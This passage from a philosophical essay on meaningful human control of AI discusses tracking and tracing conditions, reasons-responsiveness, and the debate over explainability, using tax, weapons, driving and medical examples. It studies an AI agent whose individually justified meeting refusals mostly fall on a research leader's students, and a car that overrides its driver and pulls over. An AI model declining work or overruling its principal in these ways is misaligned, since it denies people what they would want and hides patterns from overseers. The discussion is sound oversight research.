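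Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a program to give the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", including those with snow and those with green vegetation. This is a stricter requirement than Nozick's for a believer, which covers only nearby situations. The stricter requirement seems right for a machine, because its owners may well move it somewhere its designers never had in mind.

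Their military example is less secure because the story behind it is doubtful. They write that in the Falklands War of 1982 the British Navy's Goalkeeper defence system classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was French, although the Argentinians had fired it. In their account, the system tracked the missile's type, while the commanders' reason for shooting a missile down was that it was hostile. The story seems to concern HMS Sheffield, which an Exocet hit on 4 May 1982. Asked about the ship's computers, the government told Parliament that they had worked effectively and that allegations of a mistaken identification were "without foundation" (Hansard, 1983). A government has reasons to say that, but the official inquiry also listed the ship's lack of a close-in defence system, such as Goalkeeper, among the causes of its loss. The example still works as a hypothetical.

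Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew that knows about the error reads 1,100 litres and understands that there are 1,000, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel. The same gauge does not track the fuel for a new crew that has not been told about the error.

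### Four hundred pairs of tax returns

An invented example shows how tracking might be measured. Suppose the tax office gives its network postcodes, along with what banks and employers report about each taxpayer. Testers write 200 pairs of returns that are identical except that one taxpayer in each pair has declared all her income and the other has left some out. In 180 pairs, the network correctly flags only the return with undeclared income. The testers then write 200 pairs that differ only in postcode. The flag should be the same for both returns in each pair, but in 60 pairs it differs.

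The network thus responds to undeclared income in 180 / 200 = 90% of pairs, and to postcode in 60 / 200 = 30%. Each of the 180 pairs satisfies two conditionals together, because the network flags the return when income is missing and would not have flagged it otherwise. In the other 20 pairs, it either flags both returns, so an honest taxpayer faces an inquiry, or flags neither, so a dishonest taxpayer escapes one. Officials also have a moral reason to treat like cases alike, but in 30% of the postcode pairs, whether the network flags a return depends on where the taxpayer lives.

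An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. If fraud is more common in certain districts, postcodes will improve the network's accuracy, as snow did in the wolf example. Averaging the two results would also mislead. The network responds correctly in 180 + 140 = 320 of the 400 pairs, or 80%. Another network could reach the same 80% by responding to undeclared income in only 120 pairs and never to postcode. It would miss far more fraud, or flag far more honest people, but it would not treat anyone differently because of their address.

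Nozick's conditionals are either true or false, but these results are percentages, so somebody must decide how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this requires a reasonable threshold, which will vary with the purpose. They would expect a health care robot to respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot. The tax office needs two thresholds, a minimum for undeclared income and a maximum for postcode. Its network fails if the office sets them at 85% and 5%, but passes if the office raises the maximum for postcode to 35%. The right maximum depends on how much unequal treatment the office may impose on people to catch fraud, which cannot be determined from the test results.

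A threshold also doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose that the 20 pairs in which undeclared income made no difference all concern farmers, and that the network flagged both returns every time. Those farmers would be in the same position as the person Tony slaps. Declaring all their income would not protect them from an inquiry, even though the network scores 90%.

Checking decisions one at a time can also miss patterns across them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings, each time with a good justification, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising them and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal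 reveals it. A system can therefore fail to track a reason even when a reviewer would approve each of its decisions.

Engineers can sometimes improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had lanes to itself. The car would be no better at recognising cyclists, but it would no longer meet situations where that mattered.

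### Tracing

The tracing condition addresses the possibility that a system could track all the right reasons without any human having taken responsibility for it. In the philosophy of responsibility, "tracing" means following responsibility back to an earlier time. A drunk driver who causes an accident may be unable to control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would not trace back to him.

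The drunk driver example involves only one person, at two different times, but autonomous systems involve many people and machines, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system, but he may override it in some circumstances, such as when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding his own. Before taking charge of the aircraft, he ought to check that its systems will let him do what he should, or have someone check for him. If neither happens and the systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check.

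But the pilot cannot inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them has failed through no fault of the pilot's, the responsibility may trace back to that person or to the designers. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can make their checks without undue difficulty.

From this Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the full tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one who:

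- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

The purpose is partly to prevent harm. Someone who knows what a system might do and expects to answer for it has the means and a motive to step in before anything goes wrong.

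A rule alone does not put such a person in place. Roorda, a writer on military targeting, argued that NATO's existing procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control even if nobody approved each individual attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedures assume. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians are nearby, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether anyone can switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take it over. Making a general responsible for these judgments does not give them the knowledge to make them.

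### When knowledge and responsibility lie with different people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the tracing condition fails even though nobody means harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well, but they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions, so they do not feel responsible for how anyone uses it. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. The programmers meet part (a) and the commanders meet part (b), but no one meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap.

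One person must have everything required, rather than the two groups having it between them, because people who know of a problem may not tell those who would act on it. A programmer who knows that the weapon confuses fishing boats with attack craft has no motive to warn anyone if she regards its use as the army's business, so a commander who would gladly act on the warning never receives it.

Whether the case leaves a gap depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the army offered a course on the weapon and the commanders didn't bother to attend, they were in a position to understand its limits, and a strict judge could say that they met both parts. The programmers could probably have worked out that people would blame them for keeping quiet. The gap is more convincing if no course existed and the programmers had no way to learn how the army would use the weapon. Even then,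 the reasoning about the drunk driver suggests going back another step, to whoever sent commanders into the field without training. That person may deserve blame, but the tracing condition remains unmet unless they were also in a position to understand the weapon.

### One weapon, four situations

A system can meet both conditions, either one alone, or neither. For example, a gun that defends ships might reliably distinguish attacking boats from harmless ones in open water, but be unable to tell attacking boats from fishing boats in a crowded harbour.

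A well-trained commander knows this and knows that she will have to answer for the gun, so she uses it only in open water. There it fires on attackers and leaves passing trawlers alone, which meets both conditions. One day, in a hurry, she leaves it running in harbour and hopes that no fishing boat will come close. It now meets only the tracing condition, because it cannot respond to her wish to spare the fishermen. If it sinks a boat, an inquiry could easily find someone to blame. Roorda would count even this as meaningful human control, since the commander's decision was conscious and culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions rule it out, because a person can be to blame for a weapon's behaviour without having had it under control.

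Now suppose the gun's commander believes it works everywhere, while its programmers know it doesn't but think its use is none of their concern. In open water the gun behaves as it did before. It meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, and nobody is likely to notice the problem because nothing goes wrong. When the commander is ordered into the harbour, the gun meets neither condition and fires on a fishing boat, which surprises him but not the programmers.

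Tracing provides a person who can fairly be asked to answer for a decision, and tracking affects whether that person's answer is true. If a taxpayer asks why the office chose her, an official may say that her return showed signs of undeclared income and that her address had nothing to do with it. But if the network's flag depends on postcode in 30% of the test pairs, the official can't honestly promise that her address played no part, even if he is willing to take responsibility.

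### How much intelligibility control requires

Neither condition requires anyone to understand a system's inner workings. The testers in the invented example learned what the network responds to by changing its inputs and comparing the results, and they could have done the same with a network that nobody could explain. Part (a) of the tracing condition is more demanding, since it requires a person to know what the system can do, where it fails and what its use may lead to. But a good pilot can know all that about a collision avoidance system without reading its code.

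Some writers think control requires more than the tracing condition does. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that interpretability is the basis of meaningful human control because people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system makes its decisions. The pilot is a counterexample if he knows when to override the system. Umbrello and van de Poel also ask for more, namely an agent who understands a system's inner workings.

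Still, what we know about a system's behaviour depends on which tests were run. Testers who never thought of comparing postcodes would have correctly reported that the network responds to undeclared income 90% of the time. Looking at what a system has learned can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as it did with the pneumonia model. The husky study offers some evidence of this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed ten of the program's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The predictions included its mistakes about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. After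 seeing these, only three trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow.

The study was small, the researchers had planted the flaw, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow from the examples alone. Still, the study suggests that explanations can help people find out what a system is tracking. On this theory, that is their main use, and an office that could find this out another way would not need explanations for control.

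### Control in the service of bad ends

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. A commander who knows this uses it for an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. The tracing condition holds, since she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. They argue that the tracking condition also holds, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield she wants it to.

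They accept this result and say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. This is to be expected of a theory that grew out of an account of responsibility, because such an account has to cover people who do wrong on purpose. A murderer who plans carefully, for example, has guidance control over the killing.

This result puts some strain on the tracking condition, which refers to the *relevant* moral reasons. The lives of the people under attack are surely relevant, and the weapon does not respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must count the reasons of the commander who deployed the weapon to say that it tracks. The careless commander in the harbour and a commander who wanted to sink fishing boats could use the same gun in the same way and cause the same deaths, but on this reading only the second would have it under control.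 The verdict depends on whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave to be settled case by case.

The same holds for the tax office. If a minister wanted to harass the residents of one district, and his reasons were the ones the network was supposed to track, a network that responded to postcode in only 60 of 200 pairs would track them badly. Engineers could bring it under better control by making it respond to postcode more often, which would also make it more unfair.

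## Whose reasons a system should track, and how to tell

People who accept the tracking and tracing conditions still disagree about whose reasons count. The minister who wanted to harass one district is an extreme case, but the question comes up whenever decent people want different things from the same machine. Once someone has decided whose reasons count, engineers still have to find out whether a particular system responds to those reasons.

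### From the accelerator to the law

In *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) made an early attempt to put competing reasons in order. They discuss dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or hand over to software. A single movement of such a car can have many reasons. It steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, to get home, and to have an early night so that she will do well at work. They call reasons close to the car's behaviour proximal and those further away distal. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect what the car does only through proximal ones. Closeness is relative and does not depend on how much time passes. A rover on Mars may take about 14 minutes to respond when someone on Earth steers it away from a crater, but the intention to steer is still a proximal reason.

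Different people typically hold reasons at different distances. On an imaginary evening drive the reasons might run like this, from the most proximal to the most distal:

- the driver wants to press the accelerator;
- she wants to overtake the lorry in front;
- she wants to be home by eight, unhurt;
- the manufacturer wants the software to drive only on the kinds of road where its engineers tested it;
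- the lawmaker wants everyone to keep to the speed limit and to stop for accident victims.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules that a designer could build into the car. The car responds to a reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it responds to the most proximal of the remaining reasons. It therefore lets the driver overtake if she can do so within the speed limit, but otherwise holds her back. A designer who cared more about drivers' freedom could give some proximal reasons priority instead.

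Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the idea to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had not recognised. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, and if he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention when he failed to. A car that could do so might have slowed down and pulled over after he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

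Their rules can also produce a car that overrules its driver. In one of their stories, a tired man named John passes a wreck and tries to drive on. The steering wheel goes loose in his hands, the car pulls over by itself, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and help. They say they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars, and they think reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

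The order therefore shows how reasons are related, but not which should take priority. At the tax office, the two rules would put the minister's policy ahead of the intention of a clerk who wanted to treat everyone alike, because the policy is more distal. The rules would give the right result only if a still more distal reason, such as a constitutional ban on discrimination, outranked the policy.

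### What moves people and what ought to move them

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone notices it. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. This distinction does not depend on how close a reason is to the action, since people can be mistaken both when they turn a steering wheel and when they choose a career.

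Earlier writers mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this does not fit the theory of guidance control they rely on, because responding to motivating reasons is not enough for control. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping.

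Whether a commander controls a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war depends on which reasons the weapon must track. If motivating reasons count, the weapon is under her control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said. If normative reasons count, it fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the reasons against the attack.

That seems a better reading of "relevant moral reasons". But if people are responsible only for systems under their control, the commander might escape responsibility because her weapon was too crude to respond to good reasons. The theory of guidance control avoids this result for murderers by requiring only that they could have responded to the reasons against killing. A similar test for weapons would have to treat the commander as part of the system, since she could have chosen not to use the weapon.

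Veluwenkamp raises a different problem. Suppose classical utilitarians are right that everyone always has reason to produce as much happiness as possible. Then any reason for a car's operator to avoid a crash is equally a reason for its designer. A car that tracked such reasons perfectly would give no clue about which of them was responsible for it. He sees three ways out:

- deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would mean rejecting a large family of moral theories;
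- return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and find a new justification for the tracking condition;
- let the tracing condition alone settle who is responsible, while tracking concerns only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

Veluwenkamp finds the last option the most plausible. Baum and colleagues, in their work on AI agents, reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. A research leader has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, so an AI agent that tracks this reason tracks one of her reasons. They accept that the reply works only where someone occupies such a role. Even then, the role may not identify one person. The minister, the head of the office and every clerk all have a duty to treat taxpayers alike, so even if a network followed that duty, we could not tell from that which of them should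 answer for its mistakes. Veluwenkamp's last option handles that case better.

The normative reading is also hard to reconcile with people's right to make bad decisions. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent normative reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that respect for the man's choices is itself a normative reason to obey. But the car should presumably refuse if he told it to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge, so its designers would need to know which bad choices deserve respect.

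### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski's main objection applies even if everyone agrees on which reasons matter. Sometimes the reasons don't make either of two options better, but don't make them equally good either. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, but for many people it doesn't. Raz thought that most choices are like this, and that reason permits several options without requiring any of them.

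Philosophers disagree about why this happens and what to do about it. Some blame vagueness. "A better career" might mean one that pays better or one that is more absorbing, and the chooser can settle the question by choosing one meaning. Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, a person can then commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it, and people shape who they are through such commitments.

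Kozlovski argues that existing proposals about which reasons a system should track all assume that reasons will settle the choice. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, because the reasons for law and for the clarinet are both normative. Excluding some reasons in advance does not help if the remaining ones conflict. Ordering reasons by closeness would work only if designers could measure them on one scale, which may not exist in many cases. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Engineers could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate a best response, but the precision would be false.

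This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that closeness is relative and do not claim that it measures a reason's weight. Their rules only require reasons to be ranked by closeness. But the rules don't help when two reasons are equally distal, as justice and deterrence may well be, so the objection still applies in such cases.

A system can track reasons by ruling out the responses they forbid, such as executing soldiers who complained politely. Choosing among the remaining responses is harder. Suppose software for allocating organs settles every close case in favour of the younger patient. Each recommendation is defensible, but together they amount to a policy that perhaps nobody chose. Testers could detect the policy by comparing pairs of cases, but they could not tell from the reasons whether it was the right one.

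For tracing, Kozlovski considers systems that recommend a decision to a human. He asks whether we can blame the person who follows the recommendation, whether she can justify the decision, and whether it expresses her own values. Kozlovski thinks the answer to all three is no for Herbert, the manager who unknowingly follows a biased hiring system and so becomes its messenger. An explanation looks like the obvious remedy, and the earlier paper on Herbert by Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggested that it should include the strength of each reason.

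If thousands of variables each contribute a little, an explanation that singles out a few may mislead, and assigning exact strengths to the reasons may impose an order they lack. Kozlovski accepts that an explanation might still be good enough for questions of blame, because there it mainly has to show that the decision did not rest on a bad reason such as race.

Justifying a decision takes more than giving a true explanation of it. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, the planner answers that it is not, only that creaminess is a good thing about bananas. The explanation is true, but it does not show why the user should have the banana.

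The same gap is serious when software allocates organs. A doctor who learns that the software chose patient A because of her age still cannot explain to patient B's family why age outweighed everything in his favour. To do that, she would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. Without knowing them, she also cannot tell whether the decision reflects her own values or the designers', and because either choice looks reasonable, she may see no grounds for challenging the software.

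Kozlovski offers no full solution. Designers could have the software detect such cases and pass them to a human, but if they are common, the software will not help with many of the hardest decisions. Designers could also build in a method for settling these cases, which they would then have to disclose.

### Whether closing the gap requires an explanation

In a passage from *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024) that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio called the explainability of algorithms "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps, though he considered it a useful part of a larger strategy.

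The organ case supports his claim that understanding a system's recommendation is not sufficient to justify following it. A complete and accurate account of the software might show only that the reasons permitted either choice and that the program picked A. The doctor would then fully understand the recommendation but still have no justification for preferring A to B.

Necessity is harder to judge, because it depends on what the doctor is supposed to answer for. If she adopts the recommendation as her own judgment, she needs to know what it is based on. But the hospital could have the software list every patient with an acceptable claim and leave the choice to her. She could then truthfully say that the reasons allowed either patient, and explain what she prioritized in choosing A. Or a committee could decide in public that a lottery will settle close cases, and answer for that rule. Neither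 arrangement requires anyone to explain how the software works internally, although somebody must have good evidence that its list is sound.

Santoni de Sio's claim therefore holds only where an institution has done some work in place of the explanation. Most of Kozlovski's examples concern a person who receives a single recommendation and has nothing else to rely on. That person may need an explanation, even if it is not enough.

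### Turning the conditions into requirements

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. A team of engineers, designers and philosophers, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to close that distance with four properties that a system of humans and AI should have:

1. **A moral operating domain.** Car makers already specify the conditions in which their software can drive. The team would add the conditions in which a system ought to operate, and keep it within both limits. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is outside its moral domain.
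2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the software need pictures of the task, and of each other's abilities, that fit together. If the driver believes the car is in charge while the car is relying on the driver, nobody is steering.
3. **Ability and authority to control.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. In short, ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.
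4. **Links to responsible humans.** People who make morally important decisions about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, others should be able to follow any outcome back to those decisions.

One of their examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned from current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets the pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The employer may want to reduce discrimination, while a candidate may want a say in how she presents herself. The moral domain should take account of both reasons. The candidate and the software may also represent "creativity" differently. A manager who merely signs the resulting list has authority without the ability to use it. If the evaluations were prejudiced, an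 investigator should be able to find out who decided to train on them and whether that person considered the risk.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each of the four properties as a matter of degree. A system must have all four to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having them does not guarantee it. They admit that their demand for explicit links goes further than the original tracing condition. They also think explanations can be essential for making people aware of their responsibility, which puts them somewhat closer than Santoni de Sio to the defenders of explicability.

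For AI agents, Baum and colleagues propose a written "normative agenda", which resembles the moral operating domain. The person who delegates the work sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand a decision back. She inspects what the agent does and revises the agenda when she finds a problem, such as meeting refusals that mostly affect students. The agenda also offers a way to test tracking, by changing an instruction and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Baum and colleagues warn that the agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

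### What researchers have measured

Most attempts to measure meaningful human control have concerned cars. Suryana and colleagues (2025) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study found gaps between what drivers expected and what the cars did, and that drivers followed the required procedures inconsistently. The method shows where control fails but does not score how much control there is.

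In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator. In some trials the driver and the software both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In others, a firm enough push by the driver switched the software's steering off for a while. In every trial with automation, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Afterwards the drivers rated, among other things, how much control they had, how well they and the car understood each other, and how responsible they felt. The researchers based these questions on the last three of the four properties, leaving out the moral operating domain because it was the same in both kinds of trial.

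The data confirmed one of the 15 predicted links between the ratings and what the drivers did. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control. The group was small, and all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community, so the unconfirmed links may exist but have gone undetected.

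The one confirmed link also shows a limit of the method. The software followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to anyone, so it never understood the drivers. George and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that careful tuning can make people feel understood by a car that does not respond to their intentions. Ratings of how understood people feel therefore cannot establish that a system meets the tracking condition. To establish that, researchers would have to change a driver's reasons and see whether the car's behaviour changed too, as in the invented test with pairs of tax returns.

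Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a more direct attempt to quantify tracing. An earlier model of automated driving estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and combines the results into a score. This score measures people's capacity to control a system, whereas the simulator study measured how control feels to them, so a driver could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

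### Too many meanings

These two very different measurements share a name, which supports a complaint by Robbins, the philosopher who rejects a separate principle of explicability. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary from the University of Bonn, reports his finding that the phrase covers several separate questions, including which humans count, whether designers, operators, governments and the people affected each have the control they need, and whether people control the training data, the inputs or the outputs. The phrase might even mean that humans should keep control of the things that make life meaningful.

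Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can set that last meaning aside because their theory is about responsibility. Their position is weaker on which humans count, because they leave that to be settled case by case. Calvert also complains that people use the term in increasingly different ways, and proposes common principles and a single framework for every field, from weapons to surgery. Shared definitions would let engineers compare their results and keep them from mistaking a driver's confidence for control. They would not settle the disagreement between the minister and the clerk, who could agree on every definition and still want the network to select different people.

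## The case against requiring explanations

Critics of explicability need not have anything against explanations. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, grants that a forecaster might learn about the weather from knowing what a good model had noticed. He rejects a principle that makes it wrong to use an AI system without an explanation. His argument has five steps:

1. People want explanations of AI decisions in order to control them, which means being able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule each one.
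2. An explanation gives them this control only if it states the considerations behind the decision.
3. Only some decisions need such an explanation, namely those that can harm someone, whoever or whatever makes them.
4. The explanation is useful only to a person who already knows which considerations are acceptable.
5. A person who knows that can write the considerations into an ordinary program, whose code shows its reasons, and has no need of machine learning.

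Robbins compares AI with his daughter. He expects her to say why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks requiring AI in general to be explicable is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to require this of children in general.

He does not count a description of the machinery as an explanation. AlphaGo's makers have described how the Go program picks the move its search visited most often, but that does not explain why a particular move was good. A good track record is not a reason for a decision either. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge in a patient, nobody would accept her reputation as a justification.

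Robbins would judge software by its results when its decisions can do little harm. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he says, the patient is no worse off than without it, though he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to depend on it. He is much stricter about harmful decisions. If a decision requires an explanation, as refusing a loan does, he thinks nobody should leave it to machine learning.

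### The catch and the tax office

By Robbins's own standard, a flag that can start a year-long tax inquiry needs explaining. It differs from a bank's fraud alert, which a customer can clear up by confirming the purchase. The tax office could reduce the harm by having the network send returns to an experienced clerk, who would open an inquiry only for reasons she could write down. But people in a district that the network flagged more often would still have their small mistakes found more often than other people's.

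If the office does owe an explanation, Robbins would tell it to list the acceptable considerations and write an ordinary program. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu reply in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people can know all the acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. For example, a law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, but still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them.

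The one-unit network described earlier flagged a return if 2*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* > 4, where *a* stood for an exemption, *b* for an earlier suspicion and *c* for an unusually large debt. A taxpayer with the exemption and the debt, but no earlier suspicion, scored 2 + 2 = 4, so the network did not flag her return. If training had given the exemption a weight of 3, she would have scored 3 + 2 = 5 and faced an inquiry. Both rules use the same three considerations, so the office can't determine which rule to write from a list of them alone.

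Robbins partly answers this by allowing that machine learning can discover things for people to test and then write into an ordinary program. If a diagnostic program relied on a specific eye colour, doctors could check whether that colour was associated with the disease. The office could likewise take its weights from training, examine them and fix them in a rule that anyone can read. But it would still have needed machine learning to find those weights, so the catch would rule out only a final rule that nobody can read.

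People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list the good ones. An official who couldn't write down everything that makes a return suspicious would still know that living in a certain street isn't grounds for suspicion. Robbins imagines software that refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. Readers can see that these are bad reasons without having a theory of creditworthiness. Such an explanation gives an official grounds to overrule the software, and Robbins says the purpose of explanations is to allow this kind of control.

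This reply defeats the claim that explanations are useless without a full list, but it covers only reasons that are recognisably bad. If the network flagged a return because the taxpayer filed it at three in the morning, an official might not be able to tell whether that was a good reason. Ruling out bad reasons also doesn't supply a good one. It may be acceptable to open an inquiry without knowing a good reason for the flag, provided the flags usually turn out to be right, since an inquiry is meant to find out whether there is a case, but it would not be acceptable to impose a fine on that basis.

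Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects that Robbins considers only the person using the software. Robbins points out that a rejected applicant who is told that her debts were too high for her income usually can't judge whether they were. Cheon answers that people subject to a decision need explanations for another purpose, to know whether their trust in it is warranted. A taxpayer, for example, may not know how much an exemption should count but does know whether she claimed it.

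Cheon also treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it, and applies it only to morally significant uses. The duty would not apply to a Go program, and a diagnostic system's accuracy might override it. Robbins anticipates this kind of reply. He says that once somebody has specified which decisions need explaining, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. That is largely right, but a defender of the principle can accept it, because the harmful decisions would still need explanations and AI would still make those explanations harder to give.

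### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared AI systems to drugs that doctors prescribed before anyone fully understood how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before its mechanism was understood. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Cheon counts London among those who would base trust on reliability instead of explanation.

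In medicine, where relevant causes are often unknown, a demand for explanations can favour a persuasive story over a treatment that works. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge stands because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors often don't, and patients have suffered when doctors preferred a plausible theory to a trial. For example, surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

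Someone who takes this view can also argue that the model in the pneumonia case was right about asthma patients' chances under normal hospital care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. On this reading, the proper safeguard would have been to test the model on the decision it was meant for. This is a fair point, but researchers noticed the problem by looking at what the model had learned.

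The comparison with medicines sets a demanding standard of evidence. Regulators approve a medicine for a stated use after trials on people. The makers of a diagnostic system would similarly have to state which decision it is for, test it on data from varied places, and run a trial comparing patient outcomes with those under current practice. They would also have to keep checking the system after release.

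A tax office would find this hard, because it normally investigates only the returns it has flagged. Suppose its network flags 1,000 of 100,000 returns, and inquiries find fraud in 700 of those flagged. The office then investigates 1,000 of the other returns, chosen at random, and finds fraud in 20. If the same 2% holds for all 99,000 unflagged returns, the network missed about 1,980 frauds and caught only 700 of 2,680, or 26%. To learn this, the office had to investigate about 980 honest people.

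Trials also can't settle the matter permanently. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, so doctors had to accept their ignorance of it. But how an algorithm works depends on people, and a company that sells an opaque program may have chosen to make it opaque.

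Babic and colleagues think people trust drugs like paracetamol mainly because of the institutions around them. A drug regulator's approval would count for little if the public thought the regulator did not care about safety. The comparison therefore supports unexplained AI only where an institution does for software what regulators do for drugs. People have much weaker grounds for trusting a tax office that tests its own neural network and publishes nothing.

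Cheon's main reply is that reliability is not enough where people are entitled to a fair process. Unlike a pill, a court or a tax office judges people, and they expect it to be responsive to their interests as well as competent. A network could detect fraud very reliably and still treat some honest people worse than others because of where they live. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the published arguments, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

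### Trusting a reliable process

The medical comparison leaves open what makes a program reliable in the first place. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed an answer for computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. They named four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which in engineering usually mean checking that the code does what its designers intended and comparing its results with the world;
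- robustness analysis, which looks at whether results hold up when assumptions change;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts.

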